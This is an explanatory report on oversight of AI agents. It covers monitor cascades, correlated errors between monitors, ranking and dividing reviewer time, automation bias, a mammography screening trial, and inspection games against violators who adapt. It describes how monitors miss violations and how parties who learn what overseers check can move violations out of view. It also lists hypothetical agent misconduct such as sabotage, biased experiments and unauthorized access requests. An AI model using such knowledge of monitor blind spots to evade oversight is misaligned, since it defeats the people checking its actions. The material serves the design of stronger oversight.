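A straight cascade catches a violation only if every stage catches it, so its overall recall is the product of the stages' recalls, 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73. Of the 100 weekly violations, the cheap monitor misses ten, the strong monitor misses nine more and the reviewers miss another eight.

The first stage's losses are the most serious because no later stage can recover them. Perfect reviewers would raise the number of violations caught from 73 to 81, and making the strong monitor perfect too would raise it to 90, but the cheap monitor would still miss the other ten. The strong monitor would have flagged nine of those ten if it had received them. Running it on every transcript the cheap monitor cleared would cost about $475,000.

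On one of the hypothetical port sensors, half of the threats produce the same readings as harmless cargo. A policy that released every container this sensor cleared would miss nearly half of all threats at the first step, however good the later sensors were. The first stage should therefore flag anything slightly suspicious and leave later stages to remove the false alarms.

### Anthropic's classifier cascade

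Anthropic built a loose first stage into the system that stops its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe four versions of the system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. For each, they paid people to look for serious weaknesses, meaning ways to get detailed answers to most of a set of forbidden questions.

| Version | Computing cost (first version = 100) | Share of real traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found per million test queries |
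|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for the question and the answer | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Cascade that starts with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

Reading the question and answer together worked better than reading them separately, but it cost 50% more. The third version therefore added a smaller classifier, at about a third of the main classifier's cost, which screened traffic first and passed about 10% of it to the main classifier. The computing cost fell by a factor of 5.4, but only part of that saving came from staging, since replacing the main classifier with a newer one cut the cost threefold by itself.

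Most of the remaining cost was in the first stage. A check that costs a third as much per case as the next one, but reads ten times as many cases, accounts for 77% of their combined cost. For the fourth version, Anthropic replaced the first-stage check with a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of numbers that the protected model already produces while it writes its answer. In Cunningham and colleagues' example for an open model, a probe needs about 20,000 times fewer operations than a small separate classifier. The probe escalates 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which averages the probe's score with its own classifier's before deciding whether to refuse. Averaging keeps the evidence from the first stage, which a simple cascade discards once it escalates a case.

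The probe can flag loosely because a flag leads to a second look rather than a refusal. If every flag led to a refusal, about one exchange in 18 would be refused. To match the cascade's refusal rate of 0.05% on its own, the probe would have to flag about a hundredth as much, so it would miss more harmful exchanges. The proportions are nearly the same in the running example, where the cheap monitor flags 5% of harmless transcripts and the two monitors together flag 0.05%.

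The evidence for the savings is strong because Anthropic measured the refusal and escalation rates on a month of real traffic. There is only weak evidence that the final version is also harder to defeat. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with the 1.7 expected at the previous version's rate, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

### When monitors share their mistakes

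Instead of running two monitors in series, a lab can run them side by side and escalate a transcript if either flags it. A violation then escapes only if both monitors miss it. If they miss shares *m*₁ and *m*₂ of violations, and *r* is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss is:

*m*₁*m*₂ + *r* × √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

Two monitors that each miss 10% of violations will jointly miss 1% when the correlation between their misses, *r*, is 0, and 5.5% when *r* is 0.5. Of every ten violations the first monitor misses, the second catches on average nine when *r* is 0, four or five when *r* is 0.5, and none when *r* is 1. Running the same monitor twice comes close to *r* = 1, because it will usually make the same mistake again.

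In a cascade, the harm comes from false alarms that the monitors share. The same formula applies, with false positive rates in place of miss rates. If the cheap and strong monitors err independently, they both flag the same 500 harmless transcripts. Even a slight correlation between their errors multiplies that number, and the lab can still afford only about 620 reviews. The last column assumes that reviewers pick flagged transcripts at random.

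| Correlation between false alarms | Harmless transcripts that both monitors flag | Violations caught for $60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 73 |
| 0.1 | 2,670 | 17 |
| 0.3 | 7,000 | 6 |

A correlation of 0.1 sounds negligible, yet it cuts the catch by more than three quarters. It means that the strong monitor flags about 5% of the cheap monitor's false alarms, compared with 1% of all harmless transcripts. That is easy to imagine, since a harmless transcript that looks suspicious to one monitor will often look suspicious to another. (Shared misses do no harm in series. They slightly raise the cascade's recall, because the two monitors waste fewer of their misses on different violations.)

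A lab choosing a second-stage monitor should therefore ask for its false positive rate on the first stage's flags rather than on ordinary traffic. Nearly all of the cheap monitor's flags are false alarms, so the lab can estimate this rate by running the strong monitor on a random sample of 2,000 flags, which costs $1,000.

### How much AI models' errors overlap

Two studies from 2025 found that language models' mistakes overlap far more than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company. They also overlapped more between more accurate models, even when those models came from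 different companies and had different designs.

The 60% figure measures how often two models that are both wrong are wrong in the same way. It isn't an estimate of *r*, since a monitor that can only flag or clear has only one way to be wrong about a given case. The pattern is more informative than the number because it suggests that the best available monitors will also be the most alike.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models, using a measure that corrects for accuracy and comparing only models from different developers. They also found that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. A monitor built from a model closely related to the agent it watches may be lenient for the same reason. Both studies used exam-style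 questions, which are very different from agent transcripts.

Studies from 2026 measure *r* more directly. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and found an average error correlation of 0.39. At that level, two monitors that each miss 10% would jointly miss 4.5%. A standard formula converts the correlation into an effective number of independent judges:

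number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × *r*)

For the nine models, the effective number is 2.2, and adding more models could not raise it above 2.6 if the correlation stayed the same. Across three sets of questions, the full panel never did meaningfully better than its best member. Human annotators' errors overlapped less, with effective numbers between 4.0 and 5.8.

The measurement closest to AI oversight covers seven layers of defence against harmful requests to a single model. According to *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), which cites the measurement, failures were correlated in all 15 pairs of layers that could be compared, with correlations between 0.30 and 0.75. Nearly all of the correlation disappeared once the researchers grouped the requests by difficulty. The layers failed together mainly because some requests were hard for all of them, so a lab can't expect to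 remove the correlation just by buying from different suppliers.

Larger groups of models fail together more often than their pairwise correlations imply. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models the same mathematics questions. All 67 were wrong on 5.2% of them, compared with the 2.3% expected from their pairwise correlations. That 5.2% is only 17 questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, a lab with several monitors should count how often they all miss the same seeded violation instead of estimating that rate from pairwise correlations.

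Some failures affect every monitor at once. *SAGE* (2026) shows that adding layers cannot push the guaranteed miss rate below the probability of such a failure. If a logging fault hides 2% of transcripts, even ten excellent monitors will miss the violations in them. The setting that switched off both blocking and logging for Anthropic's contractors was a failure of this type.

### When a weaker monitor is the better purchase

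Suppose the lab has a monitor that misses 10% of violations and wants to run a second one beside it. One candidate also misses 10%, and its misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first monitor's. The other misses 30%, but with a correlation of only 0.1. If the two candidates cost the same and raise equally many false alarms, the lab should buy the weaker one, because the pair would then miss 4.4% of violations, compared with 5.5% with the stronger one. The weaker candidate remains the better choice as long as its correlation is below about 0.18.

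Differences that large are hard to find among language models. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used probes that read models' internal activity to test pairs drawn from 15 open models on whether factual claims were true. Choosing two models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it rose slightly. For the lab, a drop in correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would justify buying a monitor that misses up to about 15% of violations instead of one that misses 10%.

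Choosing models for diversity can also backfire. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, tested five measures of diversity and found that one rose almost exactly as average accuracy fell, so a lab that chose models by that measure would mostly choose weak ones. A vote among three models beat the best of the three in fewer than 10% of groups. However, voting is a harsher test than running monitors side by side, because two weak models can outvote a strong one. A second monitor that can only add flags never loses a violation that the first one caught, though it does add false alarms.

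Adding a different kind of monitor may help more than adding another of the same kind. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic found that their probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with one classifier also worked better than combining two classifiers, even though the probe used almost no extra compute. Gorbett and colleagues found that different probes' errors were at least as correlated as the errors in the models' written answers. The two results are compatible because Gorbett's team compared probes with other probes, while Cunningham's team paired a probe with a classifier that reads text.

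The simplest test of a candidate is its catch rate on violations that the current monitor misses. In the example above, the strong candidate would catch 45% of them and the weak one 56%. If the current monitor misses one violation in ten, the lab needs about 1,000 seeded tests to collect 100 misses. The catch rate on those 100 would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. That is precise enough to rule out a near-copy of the current monitor, but not to separate these two candidates reliably.

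## Using a fixed number of reviewer hours

Even a good cascade ends in a queue that people have to read. Since a lab can't add reviewers quickly, the number of reviewer hours is fixed in any week. The lab can still choose which cases to review and who reviews them.

### Reading down to the capacity line

The simplest method is to rank the cases from most to least suspicious and review them in that order until the hours run out. The score of the last case reviewed is that week's threshold, so nobody has to pick one in advance.

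A lab that fixes the threshold first can build up a queue it never clears. Suppose a review takes half an hour, so the 581 transcripts that reach the hypothetical lab's reviewers each week need about 290 hours. If the reviewers have 250 hours, they read 500 transcripts and leave 81. After ten weeks, 810 are waiting, and a transcript added then waits more than a week and a half. Reading the 500 highest-scoring transcripts each week and dropping the rest would leave the same number unread, but those would be the least suspicious ones, and there would be no delay.

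The shadow price of reviewer time is the number of extra violations that reviewers would catch with one more hour. It depends on how far through the cases they get before their hours run out.

| Group of transcripts | Transcripts | Violations | Violations caught per reviewer hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both monitors flag | 581 | 81 | 0.25 |
| Cheap monitor flags, strong monitor clears | 49,504 | 9 | 0.0003 |
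| Cheap monitor clears | 949,915 | 10 | 0.00002 |

In the first 290 hours, reviewers catch one violation for every four hours they work. After that, they catch about one for every 3,000 hours. At $80 an hour, the cost of catching another violation rises from about $320 to about $244,000.

The team's average output doesn't show this drop. With 600 hours a week, reviewers would catch an average of 0.12 violations an hour, but the last 310 hours would produce only about a tenth of a violation in total. The drop is this steep because each monitor only flags or clears, and graded scores would make it more gradual. Even then, a lab deciding whether to hire should look at what reviewers find near the bottom of the list rather than at their average.

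A lab can also use shadow prices to split reviewers between queues. In the earlier training-environment example, two flags in three were correct, compared with one in seven for the agent transcripts that reach reviewers. If the reviews take equally long, reviewers find almost five times as many violations per hour in the environment queue. The agent queue should come first only if its violations are at least about five times as harmful. Otherwise the lab should move hours to the environment queue until the next hour is worth the same in both.

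### What to rank by

A monitor's score estimates how likely a case is to be a violation. That is an obvious thing to rank by, but some likely violations are trivial, and others are already beyond repair. One alternative is to rank by the monitor's uncertainty, which is greatest when it puts the chance of a violation at 50%. Another is the expected gain from a review:

expected gain per hour = chance of a violation × harm × chance that the reviewer changes the outcome ÷ hours needed

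Suppose four transcripts are left in the queue, with harm measured in arbitrary units.

| What the agent may have done | Chance of a violation | Harm | Chance the reviewer changes the outcome | Hours | Expected gain per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: deleted a shared test database last week | 95% | 4 | 10% | 1 | 0.38 |
| B: requested access rights it should not have, not yet granted | 30% | 20 | 90% | 1 | 5.4 |
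| C: read a file it did not need | 50% | 1 | 50% | 1 | 0.25 |
| D: biased a long series of experiments | 80% | 10 | 60% | 4 | 1.2 |

The order by score is A, D, C, B. By uncertainty it is C, B, D, A, and by expected gain it is B, D, A, C. A reviewer with one hour left would read a different transcript under each rule. Reading B prevents 14 times as much expected harm as reading A, although B has the lowest score of the four.

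Uncertainty is the right measure in some systems, though it does poorly in this example. Suppose software blocks every action with a violation probability *p* above 50% and allows the rest. Without review, the chance of a mistake is the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. A perfect reviewer removes that chance, so reviews are most valuable when *p* is near 50%. Muric and Minton (2026) use this argument in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* to recommend two thresholds, with people deciding the cases between them and software deciding the rest.

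In the running example, a flagged violation goes through unless a reviewer reads and confirms it, so the value of a review keeps rising with *p* up to 100%. A lab therefore needs to know what happens to unread cases before it chooses a ranking.

The relative cost of the two errors matters as well. Software that minimises expected cost should block an action when *p* exceeds:

cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

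If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the software should block every case with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. The doubtful cases are then the ones near 1%, and a case at 50% should clearly be blocked.

Muric and Minton simulated 10,000 cases at a time to see how much review is worth doing. They measured performance by F1, a score between 0 and 1 that combines precision and recall. In a population with equal numbers of confident positives and negatives, reviewing 20% of cases gave an F1 of at most about 0.93, and each further increase in review helped less. On scores from their own record-matching software, reviewing under 3% of cases gave an F1 above 0.985. They had no correct answers for those records, so that result depends on the software's probabilities being accurate. They also assumed that reviewers never make mistakes.

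### When ranking by expected gain helps

A review has no value if no verdict would change what the lab does. Suppose the lab blocks actions with an estimated risk above 10%, the monitor estimates 2% for one action, and even a worried reviewer would raise that only to 8%. The reviewer has information the monitor lacks, but the action goes ahead either way. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) proves that the value of consulting a person equals the expected loss from keeping the machine's choice after hearing the person's opinion.

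They tested a ranking based on this quantity on 500 chest X-rays. Five radiologists had each looked for five conditions, giving 25 radiologist-condition pairs. For each pair, a policy chose 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the images for the radiologist to read, and an AI model decided the rest alone. The main comparison policy chose the images closest to the point where the AI's decision would flip.

When misses and false alarms were weighted equally, ranking by expected gain was clearly better than the simpler policy. At a 5% budget it did better in 20 of the 25 pairs and worse in two, and at 50% it did better in all 25. When a missed disease counted five times as much as a false alarm, the two policies usually tied, and at the 50% budget the simpler one was slightly ahead on average. When a false alarm counted five times as much as a miss, review hardly helped under either policy, because in 18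 of the 25 pairs the radiologist's opinion never changed the estimated best decision.

Using the wrong error weights did more damage than using the simpler policy. Shah and colleagues ranked images as if both types of error were equally serious, then scored the results with misses weighted five times as heavily. At budgets up to 20%, the policy chose none of the images it would have chosen with the right weights.

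Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, compared two policies for choosing which answers to review. They wrote 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims, and put controlled errors in half of the answers. A reviewer could read 144. One policy ranked the answers by estimated risk of error. The other ranked them by expected gain, which is that risk multiplied by how serious and how repairable errors of that type usually are.

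| Share of wrong answers, averaged over 32 runs | Ranked by risk | Ranked by expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Left unreviewed | 60.5% | 60.0% |
| Left uncorrected after review | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| Left unreviewed, weighted by severity | 54.9% | 66.8% |

The expected-gain policy caught no more wrong answers than the risk ranking, which had almost reached the limit, since 144 reviews can catch at most 40% of 360 errors. But the available evidence could correct about 102 of the errors caught under expected gain, compared with 43 under the risk ranking. Expected gain also left a larger share of serious errors unread. Reviewers following it read nearly all the answers with altered numbers, which are easy to fix, and none of the answers that overstated the scope of a finding.

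That last result matters for oversight because a rule that favours fixable cases will neglect subtle and serious ones if it treats hard-to-fix cases as not worth reading. The advantage of the expected-gain ranking also depended on guessed repairability values. When Park and colleagues raised all of these by 0.2, it left slightly more errors uncorrected than the risk ranking did. The study also defined both repairability and successful repair by error type, so it does not test how well human reviewers would correct the answers.

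The formula also treats each case separately. If 30 flagged transcripts come from the same defect in the same model, the first confirmed violation may lead to a fix, and the other 29 reviews add little. It makes sense to group similar flags and read one or two from each group before reading the rest.

A rough estimate of expected gain is probably enough for most labs. They can sort cases into a few levels of harm, put actions that someone can still stop ahead of finished ones, and rank cases within each level by the monitor's score. This is precise enough to separate cases as different as A and B, and it doesn't require knowing whether a reviewer has a 50% or a 60% chance of changing the outcome.

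### Dividing cases among unequal reviewers

Reviewers differ in skill, and one who is excellent at reviewing code may be weak on biology. "Learning to defer" methods train software to predict which reviewer, human or machine, is most likely to judge a case correctly, and to send the case there. Early methods didn't limit workloads, so they could send every case to the best human reviewer.

The software has to assign the whole batch together, because giving each case to the best reviewer still available can result in fewer correct verdicts. Suppose reviewer 1 is right on 95% of coding cases and 90% of biology cases, while reviewer 2 is right on 90% and 60%. Each has time for one case. If the coding case arrives first and goes to reviewer 1, reviewer 2 gets the biology case, and the expected number of correct verdicts is 0.95 + 0.60 = 1.55. Swapping the cases gives 0.90 + 0.90 = 1.80. The better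 reviewer should therefore take the case on which the other is weakest.

Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) built such a system for bank fraud in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*. One model estimates the chance that an application is fraudulent, and a second predicts how likely each analyst is to judge it correctly. A solver then finds the best assignment that keeps every analyst within their workload limit. The second model needs only one analyst's judgment per past case, which makes the method far more practical than earlier ones that generally needed every analyst's opinion on every training case.

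The test used a million synthetic account applications, of which 1.1% were fraudulent, and nine simulated analysts. Across six scenarios with different alert rates and error costs, the method reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. In the scenario with the lower alert rate and the standard costs, that cost was 15% lower than with random assignment and 6% lower than with the method that gives each case to the best analyst still available. The method was no better than random assignment in one scenario, where the model of the analysts could not reliably predict who would be right.

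A small review team would often be in that position. Alves and colleagues trained on about 2,900 decisions per analyst. If ten reviewers shared the hypothetical lab's 581 weekly cases equally, each would need 50 weeks to make that many decisions. Only about eight of each reviewer's weekly cases would be violations, so the lab would learn even more slowly which kinds of violations each reviewer misses. Until it has better data, it could match cases to reviewers' known specialisms.

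Matching cases to reviewers by skill also distorts performance records. If the software gives the hardest cases to the best reviewer, that person's accuracy will appear to fall. Alves and colleagues suggest occasionally giving everyone randomly chosen cases, which allows a fair comparison and supplies new training data.

Later work has focused on which cases to review rather than on how to divide them within a team. Shah and colleagues compared their ranking with other methods, including a learned deferral rule. With all errors weighted equally and a 5% review budget, a simple version of the rule achieved only a third of their method's improvement. Replacing its classifier with a small decision tree raised that to 87%. The choice of learning algorithm therefore explained most of the gap, and they accept that a good enough deferral system could produce the same ranking as theirs.

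### Rare violations, long shifts and trust in the machine

In the running example, every reviewer has a fixed recall of 90%. In practice, recall depends on what else is in the queue, how long the reviewer has been reading and what monitor output they have already seen.

In visual search experiments, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. People who rarely find a target tend to stop searching sooner and need stronger evidence before reporting one. The experiments used images, so the effect on people reading transcripts could be larger or smaller. Even a moderate drop in reviewers' recall, from 90% to 70%, would mean the hypothetical lab caught 57 violations a week instead of 73.

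A lab therefore shouldn't assume that its reviewers will have the same recall on real work as on a test set in which half the cases are violations. Staging the checks helps by raising the share of violations that reviewers see, from one in 10,000 among random transcripts to one in seven at the end of the cascade. The earlier calculations left out this benefit. Seeded tests can give reviewers doing random checks some of the same advantage. Adding five known violations to a batch of 100 random checks costs $200 in reviewing time and raises the share of violations from almost nothing to about 5%.

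Reviewers' attention also falls when they watch for rare events for a long time. The usual precautions are short sessions, breaks and a change of task. A lab can check whether these work by spreading seeded tests across the shift and comparing recall in the first hour with recall in the last. It would need about 200 tests in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in recall from 90% to 80%. Reading the highest-ranked cases first also lets reviewers see those cases before they tire.

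The third problem is automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output. A reviewer may confirm a false alarm because the monitor reported high confidence, or miss a violation because an automatic summary left it out. If summaries omit the crucial evidence in 20% of violations and reviewers rely on them, recall falls from 90% to 72%. Reviewers can also come to distrust a monitor that is usually wrong, which may be why Anthropic's reviewers dismissed correct flags on training environments.

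Breast screening offers some evidence on automation bias, because radiologists have worked with detection software for decades. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, write that an earlier generation of this software raised false positives and costs until its use in screening was hard to justify. One remedy is to have radiologists reach a view before they see the software's marks, and another is to show them its assessment only at a later meeting about difficult cases. In their own trial, Lång and colleagues used the first remedy for the marks but showed the software's overall risk score from the start. They hoped radiologists would miss fewer cancers in the high-risk group if they knew cancer was common there, which would turn the rare-target effect to advantage.

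### The MASAI trial

That trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), is the strongest evidence available on dividing reading between people and AI. It ran in Sweden's national screening programme, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. From April 2021 to December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this standard double reading or AI-supported reading.

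In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination scoring 1 to 9, and two read each one scoring 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on examinations scoring 8 or more. It labelled roughly the top 1% as extra high risk, and radiologists had instructions to recall those women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Sixteen radiologists read the examinations for both groups, and each rolled a die before every session to decide which group to read.

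*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the results of two years' follow-up. Interval cancers are cancers that screening missed and that doctors diagnose between screening rounds, or within two years of a woman's last round.

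| Measure | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (recall) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

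Compared with standard reading, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. They needed 181 readings per cancer found, instead of 419. The increase in detection was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%).

The evidence on misses is less decisive. The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did. It shows that halving the reading did not cause a large rise in misses, but not whether halving the reading reduced them.

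Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would probably have taken more than two years to appear, and some might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive, and that low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts did not increase, which makes widespread overdiagnosis less likely. Even so, the higher sensitivity in this trial doesn't mean that the AI prevented a dangerous miss for every extra cancer found.

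Radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women the software labelled extra high risk, despite their instructions, and false positives barely changed. This is reassuring about one form of automation bias, recalling women just because the software flagged them. However, Lång and colleagues warn that trust in the software could grow once people believe it is safe, and a 20-month trial may be too short to show that.

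The safety analysis by Lång and colleagues, which covered the first 40,000 women in the AI group, gives an example of how the value of a review falls as the reader goes down the list.

| AI risk score | Examinations | Cancers detected | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, extra high risk | 490 | 136 | 4 |
| 10, other | 2,385 | 72 | 33 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |

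About two thirds of all readings went to the lowest-risk group, where radiologists found six of the 244 cancers. An overseer strictly following the capacity rule would have stopped before reaching that group. The Swedish programme kept a human reader for every woman, so the trial did not test what happens when software clears cases alone.

The trial also cannot separate the effect of ranking from the effect of the marks on the images, since the AI group had both. Other ways of using AI have produced different gains. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, compares MASAI with a Swedish study in which AI replaced one of the two radiologists and detection rose by 4%, and a Korean study in which AI assisted a single reader and detection rose by 13.8%. The review calculates a combined estimate but advises against using it, because the studies were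 designed to answer different questions.

AI oversight lacks several of the conditions that made MASAI work. The most important is that missed cancers tend to be discovered later. Biopsies confirm the positive cases, and a national system of care records many of the cancers that screening missed within a few years. A lab may never learn about an act of sabotage that its reviewers cleared, so it has no equivalent of the interval cancer rate.

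Cancer was also about 80 times as common among the women screened as violations are among the hypothetical lab's transcripts. Radiologists could read every examination at least once, at an assumed pace of 50 an hour. At that pace, reading each of the lab's million weekly transcripts once would take 20,000 hours a week. Nearly all the radiologists had more than five years' experience, and they used one version of the software and one make of X-ray machine throughout. A lab's reviewers have to keep up with new agents and new monitors, and a monitor's accuracy on the last model may not carry over to the next. Finally, people who misuse AI systems can learn which cases attract attention, whereas tumours do not change their appearance in response to how radiologists choose what to read.

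## Choosing where to look when the overseen party can adapt

Companies that would rather not follow a rule, like people who misuse AI systems, can learn what their overseers check. Once they move their violations elsewhere, reviewers who rely on a ranking based on last month's cases will look in the wrong place. *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (Kolokoltsov and Yang, 2015) traces the study of this problem to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to monitor each other's compliance with arms control agreements. Much of the resulting theory concerns how often to inspect and why to choose inspections at random.

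### How much inspection makes a violation unprofitable

In the simplest inspection game, one player decides whether to violate a rule and the other decides whether to inspect, and neither sees the other's choice first. Suppose that an undetected violation gains *g*, getting caught costs *p*, and an inspection misses a violation with probability *b*. If the inspector inspects with probability *q*, the chance of getting caught is *q*(1 − *b*). A violation stops paying when:

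*q* ≥ *g* ÷ ((1 − *b*)(*g* + *p*))

The denominator contains *g* + *p* because a caught violator loses the gain and also pays the penalty. If *g* is 1, *p* is 9 and *b* is 0.2, the inspector needs to check 12.5% of the time. With no penalty, the formula gives 125%, so even constant inspection would not deter anyone.

The hypothetical lab can review 1,500 of its million weekly transcripts at random, and its reviewers catch 90% of the violations they read. The chance of catching any one violation is then 0.135%, so deterring it would take a penalty about 740 times the gain. The cascade catches 73% of violations, so a penalty of 37% of the gain would be enough, but only while violators don't know what the monitors overlook. Someone who did know would face no check unless the lab also reviewed some unflagged transcripts at random. Random review would probably miss a single violation, but a user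 who commits 1,000 has a 74% chance of being caught at least once.

In *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013), the same threshold is the equilibrium of the game, the point where neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Both players have to randomise, because the inspected player would always violate if the inspector never inspected, and would comply if the inspector always inspected, which would waste the inspections.

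In this equilibrium, a larger penalty lowers the inspection rate but not the violation rate. Suppose an inspection costs $40 and catching a violation prevents $10,000 of harm. With *b* at 0.2, inspecting is worth the money only if at least 0.5% of cases are violations. Below that rate the inspector inspects less, and violations rise again. Raising the penalty from 9 to 19 halves the inspection rate, to 6.25%, but leaves the violation rate at 0.5%. Kolokoltsov and colleagues credit this result to the political scientist George Tsebelis. It depends on the inspector gaining nothing from the penalty. In their own version the inspector collects the fine, and larger fines reduce violations.

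### Spreading a few inspections over many weeks

Suppose an auditor can make two inspections in ten weeks, and the company under inspection can count them. If the auditor uses both early, the company can violate safely afterwards. If the auditor always saves them for the end, the company can violate safely at the start. The mathematician Melvin Dresher solved two versions of this game, one with a single planned violation and one in which the company violates as often as it can. von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, extended the solution to any number of violations with different rewards. With *n* weeks and *m* inspections left, the auditor should inspect this week with probability:

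*S*(*n* − 1, *m* − 1) ÷ *S*(*n*, *m*), where *S*(*n*, *m*) is the sum of C(*n*, *i*) × *r*^(*m* − *i*) for *i* from 0 to *m*

Here C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* weeks out of *n*, and *r* is the penalty as a multiple of the gain. An inspection always finds a violation from the same week, and finding one ends the game.

If getting caught carries no penalty beyond ending the game, the formula reduces to *m* ÷ *n*. The auditor inspects in the first week with 20% probability, and every pair of weeks is equally likely. If the penalty is nine times the gain, *S*(10, 2) is 216 and *S*(9, 1) is 18, so the probability falls to 8.3%. A larger penalty makes an unused inspection a stronger threat, so the auditor should save it for longer.

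A smaller case shows why holding back works. With one inspection in three weeks and a penalty equal to the gain from a violation, the auditor should inspect in week one, two or three with probabilities of 25%, 25% and 50%. A company that waits until week three knows whether the auditor has used the inspection. Half the time the auditor has, and the company can violate safely and gain 1, so waiting is worth 0.5. Violating in week one brings a 75% chance of gaining 1 and a 25% chance of losing 1, which is also worth 0.5, so the company gains nothing by waiting.

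The auditor doesn't need to know how many violations the company plans or has already got away with, because the best inspection probabilities are the same whatever those numbers are. Von Stengel proves that this holds only when the penalty is proportional to the gain from the violation.

The game theorist Michael Maschler found that the auditor does better by announcing the probabilities and committing to a public lottery. The probabilities stay the same, but the company now complies as long as an inspection remains. At these probabilities the company is indifferent between complying and violating, but the auditor could make it prefer to comply by inspecting very slightly more often. In the three-week case, suppose the auditor loses 1 from an undetected violation and 0.5 from one it catches. Its expected loss is 0.8 without commitment and 0.5 with it.

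The remaining loss comes from the weeks after the auditor has used the inspection. An auditor can avoid leaving those weeks uncovered by deciding at random each week whether to inspect, with the same probability every time. The company then never knows it is safe, but the auditor's workload varies. Von Stengel suggests a rule of this kind, based on an overall frequency, as a possible extension.

Commitment is hard to maintain because an auditor whose inspections keep finding nothing will be tempted to skip them. A lottery that outsiders can verify removes the temptation. Publishing the odds does no harm as long as the draw stays secret until the inspection. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) compares this to cryptography, where a method should remain secure even when everyone knows how it works.

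### Covering several targets at once

In a security game, a defender has too few resources to protect every target. The defender chooses a probability of covering each target, and the attacker, who knows these probabilities, picks the target with the highest expected gain. For an AI lab, the targets could be streams of activity and the defender's resource could be reviewer time.

Suppose three targets are worth 10, 5 and 1 to the attacker, who gets nothing from a covered target. The defender has one unit of coverage, so the three targets' coverage probabilities can add up to at most 1.

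| Plan | Coverage of the three targets | Attacker's best expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Equal coverage | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 6.67 |
| Everything on the most valuable target | 1, 0, 0 | 5 |
| In proportion to value | 0.625, 0.3125, 0.0625 | 3.75 |
| Optimum | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 3.33 |

The optimum makes the first two targets equally attractive. If the first has coverage *c* and the second has the rest, the attacker expects to gain 10(1 − *c*) from the first and 5*c* from the second. Both equal 3.33 when *c* is 2/3. The defender leaves the third target open because the attacker would gain only 1 there even if certain to succeed, and moving coverage to it would make one of the other two more attractive. The third target needs coverage only when the defender has more than 1.7 units, because 1.7 units are enough to reduce the attacker's expected gain from each of the first two to 1.

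The same reasoning works for long lists of targets. The defender covers the most valuable target first, then adds others in order of value as coverage makes the earlier ones less attractive to the attacker. The ORIGAMI algorithm uses this approach and can handle a million targets.

An overseer can look closely at a few cases or quickly at many. Kolokoltsov and colleagues report a result by Avenhaus and Kilgour for an inspector who divides effort between two parties. The inspector should split the time between them if each extra hour adds less to the chance of detection than the hour before, but give it all to one party, chosen at random, if each extra hour adds more. Extra hours spent on an agent's transcript may add more when the evidence makes sense only to someone who has read the whole record. A lab would then do better to read a few randomly chosen transcripts in full than to skim many.

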